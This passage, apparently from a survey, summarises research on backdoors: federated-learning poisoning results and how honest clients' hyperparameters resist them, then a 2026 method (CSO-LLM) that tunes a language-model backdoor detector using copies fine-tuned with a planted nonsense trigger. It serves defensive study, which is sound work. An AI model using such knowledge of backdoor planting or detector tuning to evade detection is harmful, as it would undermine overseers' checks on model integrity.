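Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried their search in federated learning, with an attacker who controls some clients' data but not their training. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to control 9% of clients instead of 4%, and accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.4%.

In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame searched for honest clients' settings that worked against several published attacks, rather than against one deliberately easy trigger. This tests the settings on realistic attacks, but a new attack could behave differently. Lachnit and Karame expect their analysis to generalise and ask researchers to test new attacks against well-tuned honest clients, although their experiments cover only image classification.

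*CSO-LLM* (2026) uses a planted trigger to tune a backdoor detector for language models. The defender makes copies of the suspect model and fine-tunes some on clean data and others on data with a known nonsense phrase as the trigger. The defender then chooses the detector settings that catch the most planted backdoors while raising false alarms on fewer than 10% of the clean copies. Fine-tuning copies takes much less compute than training hundreds of models from scratch. But if the suspect model already has a backdoor, the "clean" copies may still contain it, and correctly flagging them would count as a false alarm.
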